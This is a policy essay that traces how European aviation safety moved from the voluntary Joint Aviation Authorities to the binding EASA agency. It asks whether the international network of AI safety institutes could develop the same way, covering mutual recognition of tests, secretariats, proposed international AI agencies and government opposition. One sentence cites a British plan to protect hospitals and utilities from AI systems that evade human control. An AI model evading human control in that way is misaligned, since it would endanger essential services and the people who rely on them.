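# From the Joint Aviation Authorities to EASA as a model for AI safety institutes

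## How European aviation safety moved from voluntary cooperation to a binding agency

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Since 2024, several have cooperated through a voluntary international network. European aviation regulators also began cooperating voluntarily in 1970, and by 2003 an agency with legal powers had taken over part of their work. Their history suggests one way the AI network might develop.

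### The first common codes

An airliner normally needs a type certificate, the official finding that its design meets safety requirements, before it can enter service. For a long time, each European country had its own requirements, known as an airworthiness code, and its own civil aviation authority to apply them. Manufacturers that built aircraft across borders, especially Airbus, therefore faced a different code in each country where they wanted to sell.

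In 1970 some of these authorities, under the name Joint Airworthiness Authorities, began to write common codes for large aeroplanes and engines. They later became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), and their codes the Joint Aviation Requirements (JARs). The introduction to the JAA's *JAR-1* (1976), a code of definitions that first took effect on 9 April 1976, lists joint ventures and easier import and export among the reasons for writing common codes. Participating authorities kept their national codes and accepted the JARs as a basis for showing compliance with them.

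The work spread to operations and maintenance in 1987 and then to the licensing of operators, crews and pilots, according to *Framework for assessing the added value of an EU agency* (Schout, 2011), which draws on interviews with officials and industry. Progress in these areas was slower. Limits on flying hours affect working conditions and airlines' costs, whereas rules about wing structure are mostly a question for engineers.

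On 11 September 1990 the authorities concluded the Cyprus Arrangements, an agreement on how they would develop, accept and implement JARs. According to EASA's *Protocol to the Cyprus Arrangements*, this agreement set up the JAA as an associated body of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a forum of national administrations that extends well beyond the EU. Sources therefore give the JAA's starting date as either 1970, when cooperation began, or 1990, when it gained a formal basis but still had no power to regulate.

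### How the JAA made a rule

The directors of the national aviation administrations set the JAA's agenda. Below them, according to Schout, a core group of 20 senior experts from the national authorities drew up the work programme in their fields, such as structural design or the use of materials. For new certification requirements, they picked pairs of experts from the same field but different countries to lead small teams, and the core group followed the teams' progress. The experts brought the US Federal Aviation Administration into the discussion and consulted industry. A draft then went out for comment, usually for three months, and the experts reviewed the replies before settling the text.

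At that point the text was still not binding. The JAA could only recommend harmonised rules, which each country had to adopt into its own law (Ratajczyk, 2014, *Regional aviation safety organisations*). Changes to legislation went through the national parliament, while codes and guidelines went through the ministry. Poland, for example, introduced the JARs through a regulation issued by its infrastructure minister on 5 October 2004, more than a year after EASA had started work. Countries that agreed on a requirement at the same meeting could therefore apply it years apart.

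The JAA's one means of enforcing its standards was to withdraw mutual recognition. Its teams monitored how authorities and maintenance organisations implemented the standards, and other members accepted the approvals of those that did so properly instead of repeating the work. An organisation that repeatedly failed to meet the standards lost this recognition, and with it business abroad. But no court backed the sanction, and a company that objected to a decision had no formal appeal.

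### Some of the requirements become Community law

The European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, was by then building a single market and wanted aircraft and parts to move freely within it. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3922/91* (1991) made ten JAA codes, in the version in force on 1 January 1992, directly applicable law in every member state. These included the codes for large aeroplanes, engines, propellers, gliders and maintenance organisations, but not those for operations or pilot licensing. Member states had to ensure that their authorities joined the JAA and signed the Cyprus Arrangements without reservation, and had to recognise products that another member state had certified under the common codes.

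The JAA kept revising its codes, but the Community's version was fixed at a set date and changed only after the European Commission, the Community's executive, had taken a revision through a committee of member-state representatives. The representatives came from transport ministries rather than aviation authorities, and Schout's interviewees described them as biased towards national perspectives and reluctant to accept binding law. The interviewees said the JAA could be developing version 12 of its requirements while the Community was still using version 3.

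The regulation also allowed for "national variants", requirements that a country imposed in addition to, or instead of, a JAR. When an amendment contained a variant, the Commission and the committee decided whether to include it in the common rules.

### One airliner under three regimes

Regulation 3922/91 splits certification into two acts. An authority makes the *technical finding* when it checks that a design complies with the requirements, and the *legal finding* when it issues the certificate in the form that national law prescribes.

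If a consortium builds a new airliner and has customers in ten European countries with no common system, each country's authority has to make both findings. The consortium has to show each authority's engineers that the airliner complies with their national code, and may have to alter the design for a country whose code differs from the rest.

Under the JAA, a joint team from several authorities made the technical finding once, against the common codes for large aeroplanes (JAR-25) and engines (JAR-E). Ten authorities then each made their own legal finding. Some of Schout's interviewees said the authorities did this routinely once the team had approved an aircraft, and gave the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 as examples. However, the JAA could not issue the certificate on its members' behalf, and a country with a national variant could still ask for more than the common code required.

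Under EASA, the manufacturer makes one application. The agency tells it which requirements the design must meet, carries out the inspections or has national authorities do them, and issues one type certificate, which all member states must recognise without further evaluation. National authorities still issue a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft.

Joint JAA teams had already eliminated most of the duplicated engineering work. EASA removed the need for each national authority to repeat the legal approval, along with the room for national exceptions. Schout's interviewees, who had lived through the change, disagreed about how much that was worth. Some thought a central agency was unavoidable, because the parts of the Airbus A380 would otherwise have had to pass through 27 different procedures. Others thought the costs were overstated, since the JAA had coped with earlier Airbus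 models.

### Why the JAA came under pressure

This mattered more after the Community began to open air transport to competition in 1988, because airlines from different member states were soon competing under different safety rules. Manufacturers were also impatient. According to Ratajczyk, the JAA's board met the European aviation associations in December 1992 to discuss a single airworthiness organisation, which industry saw as urgent. In 1998 Neil Kinnock, the commissioner for transport, complained that the JAA "has not produced the single system sought by the industry".

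The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000), which accompanied the proposal for EASA, makes the official case for the agency. Every general rule went through the JAA's procedure and then the Community's, and parties who had lost an argument in the first used the second to reopen it. JAA texts were satisfactory on safety but often conflicted with Community obligations, so officials had to screen and rephrase them. The JAA had tried to streamline its working methods under a programme called "Agenda for Change", but the Commission thought the shortcomings remained.

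The JAA's experts adopted requirements much faster than the Community did, so the gap between version 12 and version 3 arose mainly in turning voluntary requirements into law. The gap also weakened enforcement, because the Commission was unlikely to take a country to the Court of Justice over a rule that the experts had replaced long ago.

Agreement was also slow on rules that affected labour and competition. The JAA began work on operations in 1987, but common operating rules, including limits on flight and duty time, entered Community law only through an amendment of 12 December 2006. The amendment appears in the later text of the Council of the European Communities' regulation.

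The other complaint was that harmonised standards were applied unevenly. In *What does the Agency do?*, EASA blames differing interpretations of these standards for inefficient regulation and higher compliance costs. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006), a non-profit safety organisation, likewise wrote that standards of regulation had traditionally varied greatly across the EU.

Schout doubts that the JAA was failing. He found little analysis from the time to show that it was, and he points out that the ministries had their own reason to want change, because technicians from the national authorities were making European agreements without them. His evidence is mostly interviews, and veterans of the JAA may remember it favourably. Still, the version gap supports him at least on speed, since the experts in the technical fields were not the source of delay.

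### The treaty organisation that never came about

The JAA had members outside the Community, and the first plan was for a body they could join too. On 16 July 1998 the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty with those countries to create a European Aviation Safety Authority. The draft treaty gave this authority power to make directly applicable rules as well as individual decisions, so it also needed a court.

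The convention failed because those powers were so broad. Ratification was cumbersome, and the Commission doubted that the European Parliament and the national parliaments would accept such a wide delegation of power. Some states would have had to amend their constitutions. Ratajczyk, who used the Council's archives, traces this objection to the Irish and Italian delegations in June 1998, which also raised the possibility of a referendum. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that many states "were simply not constitutionally ready for this".

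The Court of Justice's case law also allowed the Community to delegate only narrowly defined executive powers to an outside organisation. A treaty body could probably have issued certificates but not general rules, so replacing the JAA with one would have left the JAA's main defect in place.

In March 1998 Germany was already arguing for a body inside the Community, while Britain still backed the treaty because it feared a further transfer of power to Brussels. In June 2000 the Council accepted the Community route as the most workable, because it could use the Community's existing institutions and court. The Commission made its proposal in September, and on 20 December the Council broadly accepted the proposed division of roles, according to *Civil aviation* (2000), the European Parliament's file on the law.

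This choice disadvantaged the JAA's other members, which had taken part in its decisions as equals. They could now participate only if they adopted and applied the Community's aviation safety law in full.

### What EASA could decide

*Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 15 July 2002, created the European Aviation Safety Agency, renamed the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2018. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the Community had exclusive competence over the airworthiness of aircraft, engines and parts from September 2002. The agency was given only some of the resulting work.

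| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Essential safety requirements | European Parliament and Council |
| Detailed implementing rules | Commission, from drafts by EASA |
| Certification specifications and guidance | EASA |
| Type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers | EASA |
| Certificates for individual aircraft, pilot licences | National authorities |
| Checks on the national authorities | EASA inspects and reports to the Commission |

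EASA's strongest powers concern aircraft design. It can issue, amend, suspend or revoke a type certificate. It can also issue airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety instructions for all aircraft of a given type. Ratajczyk cites May 2011, when EASA grounded every Dassault Falcon 7X while investigators looked into an incident. A company that disagrees with a decision can go to a board of appeal and then to the Court of Justice, a remedy the JAA never offered.

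The agency has less power over general rules, because EU law does not let an agency legislate. However, the Commission may not change the content of a technical draft without first coordinating with EASA. The certification specifications are formally non-binding, but EASA adapts them to each new design and notifies the manufacturer of the result. Ratajczyk argues that the specifications are binding in that individual case from then on.

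National authorities still approve most production organisations on their territory, and EASA relies on their staff for much of its technical work. A member state may also act immediately against a safety problem. It must notify EASA and the Commission if it attributes the problem to the common rules, and it must withdraw the measure if the Commission finds it unjustified.

EASA inspects how these authorities apply the common rules, in what it calls standardisation inspections. Its teams report to the Commission, which can then bring infringement proceedings against the state. The JAA had no such enforcement. But Schout reports that the Commission has been very reluctant to go to court in practice, and that both it and EASA prefer to let authorities learn from the findings, which is fairly close to what the JAA's teams did.

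The agency's remit has grown in steps, according to Koning's EASA slides, *Harmonization of regulatory frameworks*. Regulation 216/2008 replaced the founding regulation and added air operations, crew licensing and the authorisation of airlines from outside the EU. Air traffic management and aerodromes followed in 2009.

By 2013 the system's weak point was the national authorities, some of which were falling behind others in capability. In an evaluation published by EASA (2013), a panel of outside experts judged the system unsustainable in the medium to long term. The panel recommended allowing states to transfer their oversight duties to EASA, and requiring them to do so in some cases. Regulation 2018/1139 allowed oversight to be reallocated from member states to the agency and added provisions on drones and cybersecurity.

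### The end of the JAA, and the results

The JAA continued for several years after EASA was created, because non-EU countries still worked through it and EASA did not yet cover operations or licensing. The protocol of 25 November 2003 provided for EASA to join the Cyprus Arrangements and cast the votes of the EU's authorities wherever the Community had exclusive competence. New JAA members had to commit to seeking association with the EU system.

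On 19 March 2008, the directors general of ECAC's member states decided to close the JAA. It dissolved on 30 June 2009, and the Cyprus Arrangements ended the same day, according to a later working arrangement between EASA and Georgia's civil aviation agency.

Europe's safety record under EASA has been good. The 2013 panel found that since 2007 there had been at most one fatal accident a year involving an aircraft above 2,250 kilograms from an EASA member state. In 2012 there was one such accident in 10.5 million flights. But the worldwide rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights also fell between 2003 and 2012, and Europe's rate was only slightly lower than that of North America, which had gone through no comparable reform. These figures are equally consistent with EASA having made flying safer and with it having made no difference.

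The Commission had expected a single set of procedures to ease the burden on industry, and it estimated that the agency would need about 150 staff and €28.7 million a year. In the early years, EASA's management board, on which the member states sit, had the agency use experts from national authorities at high fees, which supported those authorities' incomes. The board also kept the price of certificates low to help manufacturers. According to Schout, the agency suffered substantial losses and serious overload as a result. He also cites the conclusion of a 2006 House of Commons report that EASA threatened aviation safety.

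Speed is also hard to judge. EASA (2023) counts over 20,000 certificates by the end of 2005, but that count doesn't show how long applicants waited. Schout found delays and reported experts' complaints of "over-engineering" and a legalistic attitude. The experts estimated that JAA measures had drawn perhaps 10 to 20 complaints each. EASA's proposals sometimes drew thousands of comments. This may be partly because the JAA worked closely with industry while drafting, whereas EASA consults more people less intensively.

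Assessments of EASA differ. The consultancy Horváth and Partners, which carried out the agency's first formal evaluation in 2007, called it a "fundamental" change and judged it effective. Peters and Pierre (2009), as quoted by Schout, thought the JAA an "amazingly loose" club and EASA better designed to express the public interest. Schout replies that EASA adopted the JAA's rules, the JARs, more or less word for word, and that the Commission and its committees might have achieved as much without a new agency. His study covers rule-making rather than certification, so it largely does not address the best argument for EASA, the single type certificate. His criticism of the evaluations is better supported. A 2008 review of evaluations of EU agencies found that most did not examine how the policy would have worked without an agency.

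## The case that the network of AI safety institutes could mature in the same way

The international network of AI safety institutes is a voluntary group, like the JAA. Its members agree on technical questions but are free to ignore what they agreed. The argument that the network could mature as the JAA did starts from this resemblance.

### The Network in late 2026

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

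The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which the members issued in San Francisco, describes a forum for technical experts to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It commits members to little, since they "plan to work towards" common best practices for testing and may share results "as appropriate". They had already run a first joint test by then, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, thought it was better understood as a gathering of bodies than as a body itself.

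According to a UK government press release of 9 December 2025, members meeting in San Diego the week before had confirmed that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name fits a narrower purpose of improving the science behind evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

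Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. In July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare and to record each change they make to a test.

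The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using tools), or how to interpret results. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

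### Which members can compel a company

According to Adan and colleagues, the EU AI Office was the only member of the network with significant regulatory authority in 2024. The office is part of the European Commission and oversees the most general AI models under the EU's AI Act. The US institute still works through voluntary means. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the US institute's task as developing guidelines and helping industry with voluntary standards.

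Britain is moving towards legal powers but did not yet have them in November 2026. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill to do so. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published on 18 November, finds ten gaps in British law and policy on AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a release.

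The government had by then proposed a partial remedy. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, partly to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. An amendment followed within days. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the clause, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The clause would apply to developers as suppliers to essential services such as energy. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with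 further legislation and consultation to come later. According to Smith, the new powers would go to the government, so the institute could remain an adviser even if the clause becomes law.

### An argument in five steps

No published proposal appears to name the path from the JAA to EASA as a model for the institutes. Writers who compare AI with aviation usually make a different point. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, as an example of a body that sets worldwide standards. *Beyond Training* (2026) mentions EASA only to show that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate.

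Several authors have, however, proposed individual steps that European aviation went through. Put in order, they make the following argument.

| Step | European aviation | The Network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Experts from different countries worked in joint teams | Reached for automated evaluations |
| Common standards | The JARs, such as JAR-25 for large aeroplanes | Not reached |
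| Mutual recognition | Members accepted one team's check of a design | Not reached |
| Adoption in national law | Regulation 3922/91 turned ten JARs into Community law | Not reached |
| A body with powers | EASA issues one type certificate | Not reached |

Each step gives a reason for the next. Institutes that test in the same way can compare results, and can then discuss which results are good enough. Once they agree, repeating one another's tests is mostly a waste of effort. But an institute that relies on a foreign test needs to know that it was done properly, which is a reason to write the standard into law and have someone check that every country applies it.

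Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly predicts that the structures governments have already built will themselves create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop countries from free-riding on others' caution.

In aviation the steps overlapped. Work on common codes began 21 years before a regulation made some of them law, and EASA started work 12 years after that regulation. The Network is two years old, so its lack of powers is weak evidence against the argument, and its completion of part of the first step is weak evidence for it.

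### From methods to standards

A standard sets out how to measure something and what result is acceptable, whereas a method covers only the measurement. JAR-25 was a standard, with requirements that an aeroplane either met or did not. The Network's document is about method, so an institute could follow it exactly and still have no basis for calling a model safe enough to release.

Belfield is less worried about this. He thinks the institutes have a standard if they agree on the best steps for evaluating a risk and then apply those steps under their national rules. That is true of testing, but it leaves open what a government should do about a bad result.

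Adan and colleagues would keep the question of how much risk to accept out of the Network, because they see it as a matter of values more than evidence. They would have the Network build agreement on narrower things, above all on what belongs in a safety framework, the document in which a company sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. They do not regard the Network as a standard-setting body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) likewise proposes that the institutes work alongside the existing standards organisations, and sets out three models for doing so, one of them open to countries worldwide.

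This division of labour is compatible with the aviation path, where politicians also set the essential requirements and left the detail to experts. But it requires political decisions, and for AI those have been slow. At Seoul in 2024, governments said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. In November 2026 the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds was still first on the British committee's list of gaps.

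The Network has also become less ambitious about interpreting tests. Its founding statement included shared approaches to interpretation, one of the subjects that the 2026 document leaves out.

### One test for ten members

If all ten members wanted assurance about the same new model and worked separately, they would run ten evaluations, and the developer would have to arrange access for ten institutes. With mutual recognition, one evaluation could serve them all.

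The form of the agreement matters too. If the ten members recognised each other's tests in pairs, they would need 45 agreements, one for each pair, and an eleventh member would add ten more. A single agreement among all members, like the JAA's Cyprus Arrangements, would make these separate agreements unnecessary.

So far the institutes have often worked in pairs. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. That list does not include accepting the other side's results in place of one's own. Other countries have since copied the arrangement, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). *Looking ahead* (2025) sets out options for the British institute and the EU AI Office, including one that comes closer to recognition. The two would align how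 they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has suggested recognition across the whole Network. *Safer together*, written shortly before the San Francisco meeting, argues that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility with all the others, saving resources and sparing developers cost and bureaucracy. It also warns against institutes relying too heavily on one another for critical safety work, since a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation.

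The savings are mostly hypothetical for now. An aircraft manufacturer needed ten approvals to sell in ten countries, but AI companies don't face ten compulsory tests, and most institutes could not run one on an unreleased model anyway. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the US think tank CEPA, reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body that got access to assess it.

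Recognition might still be useful because it would tell the other members something about models they cannot test at all. Adan and colleagues make this point about sharing results, but they also give reasons for caution. Companies may be less willing to cooperate with an institute if it will pass its findings on, and governments may not want to share results about, say, a model's usefulness in cyberattacks. For now they advise against giving the Network as a whole access to unreleased models. Companies deal with the British and American governments partly because those governments can put pressure on them, which the Network cannot do.

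### Membership and a secretariat

The JAA was attached to a larger forum, ECAC, and its members had signed an agreement well before EASA existed. Proposals for the Network would bring it to about the same stage.

*Safer together* compares three kinds of secretariat. Members could take turns running the secretariat, as in the G7, which spreads influence but risks a change of priorities with every host. One country could host it permanently, which gives continuity but risks the appearance of bias. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations could also host it, which would bring legitimacy and stable funding but slower procedures and perhaps less attention to the most advanced models. This third option is closest to the JAA's position within ECAC. Britain's role as coordinator provides some of the continuity that the Network lacked in 2024, when the British and American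 institutes shared the organising informally.

Adan and colleagues propose a small secretariat with permanent places for the countries that have the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for others. They also suggest three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would join working groups without a vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects.

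Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership to let in more countries without slowing down the technical work, and they mention associate status as a possible way to include China. European aviation also ended up with tiers, but less amicably, because the JAA's non-EU members lost their equal say when EASA replaced it. Adan and colleagues do not want their secretariat to become an independent centre of power early on, but they note that the secretariats of international organisations have tended to grow.

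### Inspecting companies or checking countries

Belfield takes the argument furthest, to an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material and inspects nuclear sites. He sets out five phases. In the first, the institutes evaluate the newest models, and in the second they use the Network to share data and test together. In the third, governments agree on safeguards at their regular AI summits. The fourth is monitoring, at first by comparing what companies publish with the regulations and with independent findings, and later by remote checks on computing chips that do not reveal what the chips are computing. The fifth is a trial of audits and inspections at data centres.

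By late 2026 the institutes had begun the first two phases. Belfield expects the remaining phases to take years or decades, and he points out that the IAEA also started small. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. EASA's responsibilities also expanded in stages.

The agency Belfield proposes would need a sanction, so he suggests barring countries that do not meet the safeguards from importing advanced chips. The JAA's only sanction, withdrawing recognition, was also economic. Belfield concedes that his plan becomes much less compelling if companies find ways to train leading models without huge concentrations of chips.

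Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify *jurisdictions* rather than inspect companies. It would check whether a country's own oversight of AI meets international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from ICAO, among other bodies. Belfield's agency would instead monitor *projects*, meaning companies and their data centres, although he considers the difference one of degree.

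EASA does both. Issuing type certificates is like monitoring projects, and its standardisation inspections are like certifying jurisdictions. The JAA had no legal powers, but its teams were already reviewing national authorities. Reviewing how members test would be the smaller step for the Network too, because no member would have to give up any decisions. But such reviews matter most where a national authority has binding rules to apply, and neither the British nor the American institute has any.

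### Whether AI companies want a single process

Aircraft makers pressed for common rules because differing national rules raised their costs. Belfield expects AI companies to reason similarly and to want to avoid supplying slightly different information in a dozen formats, undergoing repeated tests that yield the same evidence, or, worst of all, repeating an expensive training run to satisfy another country's rules. CEPA also warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping evaluations.

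During 2026, people in the industry began to ask for common oversight. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea of a US standards body. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

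The aircraft makers already had a regulator in every country and wanted fewer procedures, whereas the AI companies' leaders are asking for procedures that mostly do not exist yet. The United States could also adopt the measures in Amodei's plan alone. If other countries then followed an American standards body, the result would look more like Europe accepting American aircraft certificates than like the creation of EASA. There is also some suspicion about the leaders' motives. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

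One motive does carry over from aviation. Once the European market opened, airlines there had reason to object to competing under different safety rules. A company that has to wait 60 to 90 days will similarly want its foreign rivals to wait.

There is little evidence that differences between national rules already burden AI companies much. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and he blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no compulsory safety test for models, so mutual recognition of such tests would not have prevented the British delays. AI companies are more likely to share the aircraft makers' complaint once several countries require tests by law. If the British clause takes effect alongside the EU's AI Act, a company could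 have to satisfy two authorities about the same model, and it would then benefit directly if each accepted the other's work.

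## Whether states would give an AI agency the powers that EU members gave EASA

Companies can ask for a single process, but only governments can authorize an international body to run one. EU governments did so for aircraft design in 2002. The main objection to expecting the same for AI is that these governments had already handed over most of the powers EASA needed, decades earlier and for other reasons.

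### What EASA relies on

When the EU created EASA, it already had a legislature to pass the founding regulation and a treaty article on transport that authorized it. The European Commission cites the current version of that article, Article 100(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as the basis for its later proposal to reform the agency. EU regulations apply in every member state without national legislation, and national courts must set aside any national law that conflicts with them. The Court of Justice hears appeals against EASA's decisions. The single market gave governments a reason to accept this arrangement, because their airlines and manufacturers did business across it.

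The Network has members on five continents, and only France and the EU share a legislature or a court. Ratajczyk writes that EASA could not exist without the EU, and the failure of the earlier treaty supports this. That treaty was mainly between EU members that had written aviation codes together for decades, yet some of them thought their constitutions were an obstacle. Countries with less in common would presumably find such a treaty harder to agree on.

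A union may not be strictly necessary. Ratajczyk also describes an authority in the eastern Caribbean that serves several countries, but these are small islands that share a language and legal heritage, while Japan and Kenya share neither.

EASA also draws on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which established ICAO and gives states duties concerning aircraft designed on their territory. EU members notified ICAO that EASA would carry out these duties for them. Ratajczyk argues that this is the real basis of EASA's power to issue airworthiness directives. States have no comparable treaty duties over the design of AI models that they could transfer to an AI agency.

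### How much an EU agency may decide

Even within the EU, *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice, limits the kinds of decision an agency may make. An Italian steelmaker had challenged charges set by bodies to which the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated the task. As Ratajczyk summarises the resulting doctrine, an EU institution can't delegate powers it lacks. It may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate broad discretion, because the agency would then be making political choices in its place.

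Issuing a type certificate is compatible with this doctrine because EASA compares a design with published requirements, and a court can check whether it did so correctly. Punishing a manufacturer involves more discretion, so EASA can only recommend a fine to the Commission, which had not imposed one by mid-2014.

EASA can't take a member state to court either. Between 2010 and 2013, about 20–34% of its inspection findings were significant deficiencies that could raise safety concerns. But by mid-2014 the Commission had restricted recognition of a country's certificates only once, when Bulgaria joined the EU in 2007. Ratajczyk leaves open whether this means the system works well or cannot deal with serious failures.

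The doctrine does allow agencies to adopt measures that apply generally. The Court confirmed this in 2014, in a case that Britain had brought against the Parliament and the Council. On Ratajczyk's reading, these must still be executive measures and not legislation.

EU members therefore gave EASA less power than "binding powers" may suggest, which makes the precedent look easier to follow. But they could keep EASA's discretion narrow only because the requirements for aircraft designs were already detailed. An agency that had to decide for itself whether an AI model was too dangerous to release would have the kind of discretion that *Meroni* rules out.

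*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would grant much of this discretion. Developers would face audits if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Meroni* would not apply to a treaty among countries outside the EU, but there would still be the concern behind it that such choices should be traceable to an elected parliament. National parliaments would have to ratify the treaty.

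### What happened to countries outside the EU

The JAA covered more countries than the EU did. According to Ratajczyk, its members and candidates included the authorities of fifteen European countries outside the EU when it closed in 2009. These countries needed another way to take part in EASA, and the terms they got differed widely.

Among countries outside the EU, Norway and Switzerland got the best terms. They apply EU aviation safety law under agreements with the EU, and in return EU countries recognise their certificates and EASA carries out safety tasks for them. They can help draft rules, but they have no vote on EASA's management board or in the committees that take binding decisions. Both were already closely tied to the EU's market. Canada or Japan would have much less reason to adopt European AI law without a vote on it, since their companies can sell in the EU by complying with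 that law only there.

The process was slow for others. Every EU member had to ratify the agreement with the Western Balkan states, and it was still not in force more than seven years after it was signed. Until such an agreement takes effect, EU countries treat the partner's certificates as foreign, even if the partner already applies the EU's rules. Seven years is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT came out in 2022.

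Turkey is a more worrying case for the Network. Turkey has a vote in Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, and Ratajczyk writes that important aviation countries like Turkey find it hard to accept having no vote in EASA. By mid-2014, Turkey and Ukraine were the only Eurocontrol members that had not accepted EASA's inspections of their air traffic oversight. The countries with the most at stake are likely to object most to rules they can't vote on. In AI, the United States would have the most at stake, and it has far more bargaining power than Turkey had.

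The United Kingdom helped to build both the JAA and EASA. It left the EU in January 2020 and EASA at the end of that year. It could have sought terms like Switzerland's, but the government did not want to remain subject to the Court of Justice. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had to take back the certification of designs, which EASA had done for 17 years. States can therefore reclaim such powers, but they must then do the work themselves. The UK now coordinates the Network, for which EASA is the proposed model.

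### Where the companies are

Several European countries built parts of the same Airbus aircraft, so they had similar reasons to want common certification, but the leading AI companies are mostly in one country. The White House's science and technology director called the United States "the home of the frontier companies" and said that its four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). A common agency would give most members of the Network influence over these companies, but the United States would lose some of its control.

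National security adds to the difficulty. The EU's treaties leave it to each member state, and EASA does not certify military aircraft. Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence service. *Looking ahead* favours closer cooperation between the British institute and the EU AI Office, but still advises them to work separately on evaluations that need sensitive information or privileged access to a model, which are often the most important evaluations.

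### What governments say they want

The US government has clearly ruled out an international AI agency. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in India in February 2026, adding that governance "must be local". In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the US would press other G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Borenstein (2026) in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*.

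Kratsios then told the Security Council that governments could not let international dialogue drift towards global governance, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). The JAA underwent more or less that drift, so his remark is the most direct evidence against the argument from aviation.

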